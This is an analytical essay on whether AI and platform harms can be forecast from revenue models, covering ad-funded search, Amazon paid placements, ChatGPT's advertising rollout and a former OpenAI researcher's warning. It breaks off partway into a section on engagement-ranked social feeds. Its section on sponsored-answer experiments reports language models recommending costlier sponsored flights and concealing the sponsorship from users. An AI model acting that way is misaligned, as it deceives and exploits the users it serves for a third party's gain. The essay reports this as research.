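# Which AI harms can be predicted from business models rather than from capabilities

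## Forecasting harm from what a system can do or from how it earns money

Companies, governments and researchers try to predict the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) and online platforms will cause, so that they can act early. A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A capability-based forecast predicts harm from the capabilities a system has or will soon have. For example, a model that writes working attack code may end up in the hands of an attacker. An incentive-based forecast predicts harm from what a company or a user gains by causing or tolerating it. For example, the owner of a website that earns money per click has a reason to publish misleading headlines, whatever software the site uses.

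Most formal attention goes to capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, covers only risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the leading AI companies' safety policies also set thresholds for what a model can do and attach safeguards to each threshold.

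In April 2024, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and three co-authors at University College London made the case for looking at money. *To Better Forecast AI* (O'Reilly, Strauss et al., 2024) begins with the poor record of technological prediction. Ten years before Enrico Fermi finished a reactor in Chicago, Einstein saw no sign that anyone would ever obtain nuclear energy. If scientists of that rank guess so badly, regulators are unlikely to do better. But the paper makes an exception for harm that arises because the most profitable way to use a model differs from the way that would serve society. It calls this class of AI risk "generally knowable in advance".

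They drew their evidence from the history of the large platforms, mainly from their own study of paid placements in Amazon's search results. They argued that Amazon, Google and Facebook first built algorithms that helped users, then retuned them to protect profit as growth slowed and financial pressure rose. They concluded that the problems of social media, search and recommendation "were never an engineering issue", and that regulators should spend less effort on guessing what a technology will do and more on changing its owners' incentives.

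This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because by 2024 everybody could already see how the platforms had turned out. The profit motive also doesn't explain the timing, since the same companies wanted profit in the years when their algorithms served users well. O'Reilly and colleagues attribute the later decline to slower growth and outside financial pressure, and someone who knew only how Google earned its money could not have predicted when it would happen. The claim still deserves a proper test, because if it is right, a regulator could learn something from a company's accounts that testing its models could not reveal.

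### Collingridge's dilemma

O'Reilly and colleagues drew on the "dilemma of control", which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", because people and firms have come to depend on the technology and will defend it. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed.

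Collingridge suggested ways to deal with the difficulty of predicting a new technology's risks, though O'Reilly and colleagues read him as showing that such prediction is a fool's errand. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complained that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments, and they list his remedies. Societies can keep several technical options open, prefer designs that tolerate error, slow a technology's entrenchment, and favour decisions that they can later correct. Genus and Stirling add that the knowledge people need to avoid big mistakes may concern a whole class of similar decisions, and may exist before anyone knows how the particular technology works in operation. This helps O'Reilly's case more than the fool's-errand reading does, because a new product funded by advertising belongs to a class with a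 long record, even if its technology is new.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, most of environmental regulation's successes in the past forty years came where the technology was new but the harm ran through familiar flows of energy and pollutants. The article also lists where risk management has gone badly: where the causal mechanism is itself a recent discovery, where the harm depends heavily on how people and institutions respond, and where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and ill-defined. AI products have features of both groups. Payment per click is an old mechanism with known effects, but there is little history to show how people respond to a machine that converses with them.

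### The case for starting from capabilities

A motive cannot cause a harm until some system can carry it out. Fraudsters wanted to imitate other people's voices long before cheap software could do it for them. Because that motive was constant, the timing of the fraud depended on when the software became available. A forecaster who studied only the economics of fraud would have known that criminals would welcome such a tool, but could not have predicted even roughly when it would arrive.

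New capabilities can also create harms with no commercial precedent, which the record of earlier businesses cannot help predict. Murray and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI tell modellers to search deliberately for scenarios that were impossible before language models, such as an attack whose pace and breadth overwhelm a previously sufficient defence. The attacker profits from such an attack, while the company that built the model may earn a few dollars in fees or nothing, so its revenue is almost no help in predicting the harm.

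This argument has a weakness, because a forecast based on capabilities can be made only once someone knows what those capabilities are. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that pre-release tests often fail to predict behaviour in use.

Capabilities and business models can explain different things about a harm, which narrows the disagreement. Capabilities change quickly and spread across rival companies, so they are good evidence of when a harm becomes possible but poor evidence of why one company's product causes it and a competitor's does not. Business models differ between companies and can stay the same for decades, so they may explain why a harm is concentrated in certain firms, but not when it will occur.

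### How a capability-based forecast works

To forecast misuse, analysts usually start with a capability, then identify who might use it, how that could lead to harm, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the first part of this procedure. Analysts write realistic accounts of who might use a powerful system, what they would do with it and how much damage would follow. They use these accounts to work out which abilities would signal a real increase in danger, then set thresholds and build tasks that test whether a model has reached them.

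Murray and colleagues then quantify the risk. They sort threats by actor, target and method of attack, which gives 560 combinations in their computer-security example, and prune these to a representative set. For each scenario, they estimate the number of actors, how many attempts each makes per year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They make these estimates first for a world without AI and then for a given level of AI ability. The difference is the risk that the AI adds.

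Suppose, for illustration, that 50 criminal groups each try a certain fraud 4 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected annual loss is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million. Now suppose an AI model draws in 10 more groups, lets every group make 10 attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 8%. The loss becomes 60 × 10 × 0.08 × $2 million, or $96 million, of which $76 million is due to the model. Most of the increase comes from the number of attempts, which a test of the model's skill at attacking would not measure.

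Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, who borrow from the nuclear and aerospace industries, use a coarser formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

The middle term depends on motives, because somebody has to want to misuse the capability and expect to gain by it. So even the standard capability-based formula includes a forecast about incentives, though usually the attacker's rather than the company's. Murray and colleagues similarly criticize current practice, noting that capabilities "are only the source of risk" and that analysts who consider only capabilities often miss how attackers behave and whom they target.

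Hardly anyone can yet say how accurate such forecasts are. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a computer-security expert, who objected to all three. This suggests the expert was attentive, but it cannot establish that the other figures match future losses, and Murray and colleagues concede that data on actual harm are too scarce for that. They also do not claim that their method suits diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market, and many of the harms people blame on platforms are of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 specialists at a workshop reached no consensus on what the state of the art is. One reason it gives for the difficulty is that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor may fail, but nobody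 can do that for a general-purpose AI system.

### How an incentive-based forecast works

A forecaster who works from incentives starts with who pays a company and for what. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a hypothetical market in which competing travel agencies all rent a language model from one provider to answer their customers. The model sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The forecaster can trace a path from the provider's income to a possible harm by asking six questions.

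| Question | Answer for the company that supplies the model |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | The travel agencies |
| For what quantity? | Tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, or a subscription |
| Which proxy measure does the company optimise? | Possibly the share of enquiries that the chatbot closes without a human |
| Who bears the uncounted cost? | A traveller who loses a refund after following wrong advice |
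| Can that person notice or leave? | Only after the refund fails; the traveller picked an agency and never picked the model |
| What restrains the company? | Agencies will pay more for a safer model, since the agencies' reputations suffer |

A proxy measure is a quantity a company can count, such as clicks or closed enquiries, and uses in place of what it wants. The answer about closed enquiries is a guess. Forecasters often have to guess which proxy a company uses, because companies rarely publish their internal targets.

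Critics of profit tend to skip the last question in the table, on what restrains the company, but Tsoy's mathematical model shows why it matters. In the model, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over fees. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for travellers. Tsoy found that competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In the same market, the profit motive may lead the provider to spend too little, because it recovers through bargaining only part of the value its safety work creates for others. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

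How the provider charges also affects how much the agency uses the model. A fee per token makes each extra conversation more expensive, so the agency uses the model less. A fixed subscription on top of running costs doesn't discourage use in this way. Tsoy assumes that accidents rise in proportion to tokens, so the same model, with the same abilities and level of safety, should cause more accidents under the subscription.

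### A simple model of uncounted harm

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from the seller's accounts. A simple model shows how it affects a company's choices. Suppose a company chooses the level x of some activity, such as the number of advertisements it shows. It earns r per unit, and its own total costs are x²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. Each unit also does h worth of harm to people who have no say in the company's decision.

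The company's profit is rx − x²/2, which peaks at x = r, where the income from one more unit equals its cost. Subtracting the harm gives rx − x²/2 − hx, which peaks at x = r − h. With r = 10 and h = 4, the company chooses 10, although 6 would be best for everyone taken together.

At level 10 the company earns a profit of 50 and does harm of 40, for a net gain of 10. At level 6 it earns 42 and does harm of 24, for a net gain of 18. Going from 6 to 10 earns the company 8 more but does 16 more harm to others, so society loses 8. In general the loss is h²/2, where h is the harm per unit, so doubling h quadruples the loss as long as h stays below r.

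The result assumes that r captures the full benefit of the activity, which it often does not. If users also gain b per unit without paying for it, the best level is r + b − h. With b = 5, the best level is 11, so the company, at 10, is doing slightly too little despite the harm. Free online services give their users benefits that never appear as revenue, so an externality alone does not show that a platform is doing too much of the activity that causes it.

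O'Reilly's claim is further limited because a company's accounts contain some information about r but none about h. To estimate h, or even to know that it exists, the forecaster needs to understand what the activity does to people, which for a new technology may require knowing its capabilities. The forecaster can use revenue to predict which way the company will push, but needs other evidence to predict how much harm will result. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, which is also where outsiders find h hardest to measure.

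### Goodhart's law

Companies cannot measure satisfaction or trust directly, so they rely on proxies, which tend to become less reliable when people are under pressure to improve them. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in 1975. Central banks had begun to target monetary quantities that moved with inflation, and in most cases the relationship broke down. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) quotes him as saying that an observed regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how managers at the American bank Wells Fargo took the number of products sold to each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship. Under heavy pressure to raise that number, staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent. The standard online example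 is clickbait, which raises the click rate while satisfaction falls (*PROXIMA*, 2026).

Goodhart's law has exceptions, and a forecaster who treats it as automatic will predict harms that never arrive or turn out far smaller. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as the true goal plus an error. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the proxy rises. With independent errors and a goal that has three times their variance, each extra point on the proxy comes with a gain of about three quarters of a point in the goal, even though the correlation between the two fades among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. In another of their examples, extreme errors are common and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so the highest scores are nearly all error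 and the goal sinks towards its minimum. To predict that users will suffer because a company optimises clicks, a forecaster therefore also needs a reason to think that the most clicked items are unusually bad for the people who click on them.

### Revenue and other motives

O'Reilly and colleagues define the economic side broadly enough to include cost structure, regulation and available financing. That is reasonable in a policy essay, but it makes the claim hard to test, since almost any corporate harm has some economic motive behind it. Two narrower terms make the claim easier to test. A company's revenue model is who pays it, for what, and how the parties measure the amount. Its business model is the revenue model plus the company's costs, suppliers and plan for growth.

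Several familiar motives do not depend on the revenue model. Competition is the most important for AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and this holds whether it sells subscriptions, advertisements or tokens. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a separate risk alongside dangerous capabilities. Cost-cutting is another motive, since a firm that halves its safety staff saves the same salaries whatever it charges for. A third is career advancement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers' personal incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. The Wells Fargo accounts look like an example, because employees opened them to meet internal targets, and how the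 bank charged customers explains little of what went wrong.

Changing what a company charges for should reduce a harm that comes from its revenue model, but it may not reduce a harm that comes from a race between rivals. The remedy for the latter is rules that bind all the rivals at once.

### A test for dated warnings

Whether anyone could have foreseen a harm from the revenue model is a historical question, and dated documents can answer it. A warning counts in favour of the incentive-based method if it meets four conditions:

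1. It predates the first good documentation of the harm, such as a careful study, an official finding or the company's own admission. The time between the two dates is the lead time.
2. It rests on facts about revenue that were public when its author wrote.
3. It names the harm, the people who would suffer it, and the mechanism that connects them to the company's income.
4. It implies that the outcome would have been different under another revenue model.

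The first two conditions guard against hindsight. Leaked memos may prove years later that executives knew what they were doing, but outsiders could not have based a forecast on memos they had not seen. The third excludes warnings too vague to be proved wrong. If a columnist had written in the early days of the web that advertising would ruin it, nearly any later disappointment would have seemed to confirm the warning. A more specific prediction could have proved false, so a columnist who made one would deserve credit for being right. An example is the prediction that sites earning money per click would mislead readers with their headlines, because readers cannot judge an article before they open it, while a site funded by yearly subscriptions would lose the readers it fooled.

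The fourth condition is the most important and the hardest to check, because it concerns something that did not happen. The best evidence comes from comparing two similar products with different sources of income, or one company before and after it changed how it charges. Without such a comparison, the judgement rests on argument and deserves less confidence.

Each case then receives one of four verdicts. "Revenue alone" means a warning met all four conditions without special knowledge of the technology. "Both needed" means the forecaster could infer the motive from public facts about revenue, but also had to know what the system could do to name the harm or its mechanism. "Capability alone" means somebody foresaw the harm from what the system could do, and a different revenue model would have made little difference. "Neither" means no dated warning of either sort described the harm in time.

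Separating "revenue alone" from "both needed" takes some judgement, because every forecast assumes that the product works. A warning cannot be classed as "revenue alone" if it depended on an ability that was new, disputed or still to come. Abilities that any informed reader took for granted at the time, such as a website's ability to put one link above another, do not count as knowledge of capabilities.

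## Advertising in search engines, online shops and chatbots

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes a prototype called Google, which Brin and Page had built as doctoral students at Stanford University. Most of the paper is about engineering, but a short appendix discusses advertising, which was then the main source of income for commercial search engines. Brin and Page expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

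When Brin and Page searched Google for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. It ranked high because of PageRank, their method of scoring a page by the links to it from other pages. A search company that sold ads to phone companies would have struggled to justify that result to them. Brin and Page also described a rival engine that did not return a large airline's homepage in a search for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that search, which a better engine would have made unnecessary.

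The airline story is weaker evidence than it sounds, because search results in 1998 were often bad for no commercial reason. In the same paper, Brin and Page report that most of the big commercial engines returned nothing from the White House's website for "bill clinton", and it is hard to see who would have paid for that. But the argument doesn't depend on the story. The better the unpaid results are, the fewer ads people need to find what they want, so an engine funded by ads loses income from some improvements.

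Brin and Page gave the example of OpenText, a search engine that had reportedly sold companies the top positions for particular searches. Users were outraged, and OpenText did not survive as a search engine. But Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, such as ranking friendly companies slightly higher, because even experts find it hard to judge a search engine's results. They proposed a competitive engine that was open to inspection and run by academics, but Google, the company they founded, began selling ads in 2000.

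### What happened at Google

The 1998 argument leaves out how users respond to worse results, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the unpaid results alone satisfy a share q of searches, users click one ad in each of the remaining searches, and each click earns the company $1. The company then earns N × (1 − q) dollars from N searches.

If users can easily switch to a rival, N rises with quality. If N is 1,000 × q², for example, raising q from 0.6 to 0.7 increases income from $144 to $147, because the extra visits more than make up for the lost ad clicks. If users have nowhere else to go, N stays at 1,000 whatever the quality, and the same improvement cuts income from $400 to $300.

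People also click ads because they want what the ads offer, so the calculation exaggerates the conflict. But it helps explain the timing of the harm, which O'Reilly and colleagues left open. Under the same revenue model, a company can profit from good results while it is competing for users and from worse ones after it has won. To predict when the harm will come, a forecaster needs to know both who pays and whether users can leave.

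Slides in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote the main findings on advertising from a US federal court's August 5, 2024 ruling on Google's market power. The court found that Google had used monopoly power to charge more than a competitive price for the text ads in its search results, and had profitably raised prices far above that level. It also found that the ads had become a worse product for advertisers. Google told them less about which searches had triggered their ads, and no longer let them opt out of keyword matching, in which Google decides which searches are close enough to the words an advertiser chose.

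These findings don't fit the 1998 forecast well, because they describe harm to advertisers, the group that Brin and Page expected a search engine to favour. A company that connects two groups can exploit both if neither can easily avoid it. Higher ad prices alone don't show that users got worse search results, so the ruling supports the general suspicion of ad-funded search more than it supports the specific prediction.

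### Paid placements on Amazon

Amazon is a closer match, although Brin and Page were not writing about shops. A shopper on Amazon types a query and gets a ranked list in which some sellers have paid for their positions. O'Reilly and colleagues found that the most-clicked sponsored products cost 17% more than unpaid results, and that Amazon's own algorithms ranked them 33% lower.

This is a good comparison because the company, the technology and the shopper are the same, and only whether the seller paid for its position differs. It also uses Amazon's own ranking as the standard, so the result doesn't depend on an outsider's view of which product is best.

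Part of the gap has innocent explanations. A new product has few sales and reviews, so a ranking that rewards popularity will place it low even if it is excellent, and an ad may be the only way for its maker to reach shoppers. Brin and Page acknowledged that advertisers with something new to offer would always be willing to pay. A higher price also doesn't prove that a product is a worse purchase. It is harder to explain why the products shoppers click most are both more expensive and lower in the ranking, unless many shoppers take a high position on the page as a sign of quality.

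Amazon also has a reason to limit paid positions. Unlike a pure search engine, it earns money when people buy, so it loses sales if a page is full of poor products. It gains from selling a position only while the fee exceeds the profit it loses on purchases that shoppers no longer make.

### OpenAI's promises and Zoë Hitzig's forecast

Search engines and online shops have carried advertising long enough for its effects to be studied over decades, but ChatGPT has had ads for less than a year, so it is too early to judge a forecast about their effects. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a last resort. On January 16, 2026, the company announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription.

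In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would be labelled and kept separate from them. It would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell users' data to them. Users could turn off personalisation, and there would always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid tier. OpenAI also said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it put users' trust ahead of revenue.

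OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is useful to a forecaster because it separates permanent promises from temporary rules. Under "What will always remain true", it lists independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. It applies other limits only "during our test". OpenAI would not show ads to users who are minors or whom it predicts to be minors, or near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

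Zoë Hitzig, who had worked on OpenAI's models and safety guidelines for two years, resigned that day. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes the commentary she then wrote for the *New York Times*. She expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later versions would not, because the company was building an "economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

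Hitzig worries that ads could manipulate people by using what they have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, though she does not object to advertising as such. People confided in the chatbot partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She cites the precedent of Facebook, which made strong promises about privacy and then weakened them under pressure from its advertising business. She also accuses OpenAI of already optimising for use and making the chatbot more flattering. Her alternatives include subsidies from business customers and an independent body with real power over how the company uses data.

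### How ChatGPT chooses an ad and sets its price

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI selects ads separately from the system that writes replies. The ad system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses them to find ads that might fit. A language model trained for the job then interprets the conversation and nominates candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the system tracks what a user wants over several turns and runs an auction.

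*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the ad system as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Advertisers can pay per thousand showings or per click. In the usual form of this auction, each bid is multiplied by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

Suppose somebody asks for quick dinner recipes. A meal-kit company bids $3 a click and has a relevance score of 0.8, which multiply to 2.4. A luggage company bids $5 and has a relevance score of 0.3, which multiply to 1.5. The meal-kit company wins and pays 1.5 ÷ 0.8, or about $1.88 a click. The luggage company would have had to bid more than $8 to win, so the weighting protects users from irrelevant ads as long as the scores are accurate.

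OpenAI can earn more from this arrangement without changing ChatGPT's answers, by showing more ads, attracting more bidders or improving its relevance scores. But payment per click raises the same problem as the missing airline homepage, because a person whose question ChatGPT has fully answered has less reason to click on an ad.

Separating the two systems keeps an individual advertiser's bid from reaching the model that writes the reply, but it would not stop OpenAI's managers from comparing two versions of that model and releasing the one that leads people to click more ads. The answers would then drift towards what advertisers pay for, even though no advertiser had influenced any single answer. OpenAI's published descriptions contain no evidence that the company does this, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell.

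### Who sees the ads, and beside which questions

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, discusses who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. It is based on a study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which was published on August 5 with Ro Encarnación as a fourth author. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the study's design and results.

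The four researchers created 91 accounts that imitated users from neighbourhoods that differed in income and racial or ethnic make-up. They used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retailers and information companies accounted for about 57% of the ads. The ads were clearly separated from ChatGPT's own text, and most promoted a company in general rather than one product.

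Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds of receiving one were about 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of median household income (an odds ratio of 0.98). Across a gap of $50,000, the odds fall to about 36% of their starting value (0.98⁵⁰), or to between 28% and 47% allowing for rounding in the published figure. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but they warn that their sample was too small to settle the question.

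The study did not establish why income mattered. The simulated users may have talked about different things, or advertisers may have aimed at different audiences. Someone reasoning only from revenue might well have guessed the opposite, since many advertisers will pay more to reach richer customers. Knowing that OpenAI sells ads was enough to predict that some users would see more ads than others, but not which users.

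Companies that sell services to marketers have studied the topics of chatbot ads. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that 14.35% of ads were no closer in meaning to the question beside them than to a question picked at random. Search Engine Land reported ads on about one free-tier question in five. The academic study's totals come to fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. The rates most likely differ because the questions did, since few advertisers bid on casual conversation.

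Search Engine Land also noted that people who named a brand, such as DoorDash or Netflix, sometimes saw an ad for its direct competitor. Brin and Page had expected that advertisers would always pay to get customers to switch. Such ads may annoy the brand's owner, but they can help users by showing them an alternative.

All of this concerns the ads themselves. A clear border between ads and answers on the screen doesn't show whether the ads have changed the answers. OpenAI reported in March that ads had made no difference to its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that ads haven't reduced users' trust, but users can't lose trust over a bias they haven't noticed.

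### How the rules changed in 2026

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a paper on sponsored recommendations, puts OpenAI's advertising revenue at a reported $100 million a year within six weeks of the pilot's start. By August 31, OpenAI was reporting an annual rate of $1 billion, according to EconoTimes. The ads had reached 89 countries by October, and at the end of that month Schwartz (2026) reported 26 more countries in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*.

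OpenAI also loosened several of its rules. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August, and by then some health and finance companies could advertise. The August change was about which companies could buy ads, so it did not break the February rule about which conversations could carry them. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of the company's October announcement, mentions safeguards that still help keep ads out of sensitive conversations.

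In January OpenAI had planned to put ads at the bottom of answers. By October it was preparing to test picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). A bigger change came in September, when OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that a user can talk to after clicking an ad. A business pays for these agents, and OpenAI can truthfully say that their replies are not ChatGPT's answers, so its promise of independent answers does not clearly cover what they tell users.

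Targeting also became more precise. In October the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT to see how the system worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), the site found that advertisers can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising codes, which OpenAI matches to its users. OpenAI replied that advertisers can target the people on a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users, and that advertisers cannot see who matched. Advertisers can use shorter lists only to exclude people. The threshold is consistent with the February promise of guardrails against narrow targeting, and advertisers still don't see conversations.

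OpenAI may have tightened its rules on which chats it uses to choose ads. In February it said that it matched ads to past chats as well as to the current topic. At the end of August, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI used the current topic but not past chats or memories.

The temporary rules have changed, mostly in ways that earn more money, but the three permanent promises were still formally in place in the autumn. This is consistent with Hitzig's forecast, which allows for it in the early versions, and also with the view that she is wrong.

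### Experiments on sponsored answers

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would favour sponsors if OpenAI or a competitor allowed sponsored answers. It used 23 models from seven families as booking assistants. A user asked for a flight, and the model could choose between two, of which the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The model's standing instructions suggested favouring the sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The study ran each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user 100 times and picked the sponsors at random, so that a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

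Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. In another experiment the user asked to book a specific flight with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it raised a sponsored alternative |
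|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

A model can do well in one column and badly in the other. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to recommend the expensive flight but the most likely to leave out that an alternative was sponsored. A company that tested only for bad recommendations would have passed it. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in this experiment, so a test for lies would also have missed the omission. They point out that hiding a sponsorship could break US rules on deceptive advertising.

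Users who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for users who seemed poor. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one in about 21% of trials. Most models reacted to the user's wealth, but fewer reacted consistently to the size of the company's commission. This suggests they were following a hint in their instructions more than working out how to maximise anyone's profit. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even after the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interest.

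*Just Ask for a Table* revisited the flight experiment and found that a request of about thirty tokens, asking for a table, was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But most people who don't suspect a sponsor have no reason to ask for a table. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes an experiment by Brian Jay Tang and colleagues in which 179 participants often failed to notice ads placed in a chatbot's answers.

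These experiments don't show what ChatGPT does today, because the researchers put the commercial motive into the model's instructions, whereas OpenAI's design keeps it out. The models they tested also have successors, which may behave differently. But the experiments do show that breaking the promise would be technically easy. It would take only a sentence or two of instructions and no new capability, so the obstacles are law, reputation and the company's own rules. The results apply more directly to a sponsored agent, whose owner has a strong incentive to write such instructions.

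### What would settle the forecast

Hitzig gave no date for her forecast, so it can never be proved wrong. A reasonable deadline would be February 2029, three years after testing began. That leaves time for several versions of the product and for advertising to become a large part of OpenAI's income. If it remains a small part, the incentive she describes will hardly have been tested.

The clearest confirmation would be a change in a chatbot's answers when a company starts buying ads. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every week and count how often it recommends each brand. Suppose a mattress company appears in 20% of answers before it buys ads and 26% afterwards, while rivals that never advertise go from 20% to 21%. The extra five points could come from bias, but the company might also have launched a wider campaign at the same time, and ChatGPT might have picked up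 the publicity from the web. Asking the same questions from an ad-free paid account, on the same model, would help to separate the two explanations. Publicity should raise the brand's share on both accounts, while a bias that operates only where ads run should raise it only on the free account.

That comparison would miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for all users. To find it, someone would need internal records showing that ad revenue had influenced decisions about how the model answers. A regulator, unlike an academic, can demand such records.

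Hitzig will also be right if OpenAI rewrites or withdraws one of the three promises it called permanent, gives advertisers access to conversations, or lets sponsored text into answers with a label too faint to notice. Expanding to more countries, formats and advertisers would not count, since the company announced from the start that the programme would grow. She will be wrong if, by the deadline, advertising has become a major source of income, the three promises still stand as written, and repeated audits of the kind just described have found no advantage for brands that pay.

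### Applying the four conditions

Brin and Page wrote in 1998, 26 years before the Google ruling and before O'Reilly and colleagues published the Amazon figures in their essay on forecasting. Some bias already existed, as OpenText showed, but Brin and Page had only anecdotes, not good documentation. They relied on the public fact that advertisers paid for search. They named the people who would be harmed and explained how better results would cost an engine money. They also implied that an engine with other funding would behave differently. Amazon's paid and unpaid listings allow a fair comparison on that point, although within one company.

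Brin and Page were experts in search, but anyone who knew that a search engine puts some links above others could have made their argument. The verdict for paid placement in search and shopping is therefore "revenue alone". Confidence in this verdict should be higher for Amazon than for Google, because the measured harm at Amazon fell on the people Brin and Page had in mind, while the ruling's findings on Google's ads concern a different group. The warning was also little help in deciding when to act. A regulator who acted on it in 1998 would have restricted Google in the years when it was serving its users best.

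No one has yet documented the harm that Hitzig predicted from ChatGPT, so it is too early to judge her forecast. It does meet the conditions that anyone can check in advance. OpenAI had announced how it would charge before she wrote, the precedents she cited were public, and her proposal to subsidise free users from business customers implies that a different source of money would change the result. Working at OpenAI may have made her more distrustful, but an outsider could have made the same argument.

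Her forecast has two parts, which would get different verdicts if they came true. The prediction that OpenAI will relax its own rules rests only on the revenue model and some history, so the verdict would be "revenue alone". The verdict on the prediction that ads will manipulate people through what they have confided would be "both needed", because it also depends on how well a chatbot can use those confidences to persuade. Experiments had not settled that question by February 2026.

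## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

A social network puts ads between posts, so it earns more the longer people keep scrolling, whereas a search engine gets paid when someone clicks an ad and leaves. Critics of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter inferred that such companies would make their products hard to stop using and would favour posts that make people angry. Many also expected the anger to divide whole countries. Experiments have since supported some of these predictions much better than others.

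### How a feed chooses and orders posts

When someone opens a social media app, software collects posts that the person might see. For each post, it estimates the chance that this person will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each chance by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that reaction, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

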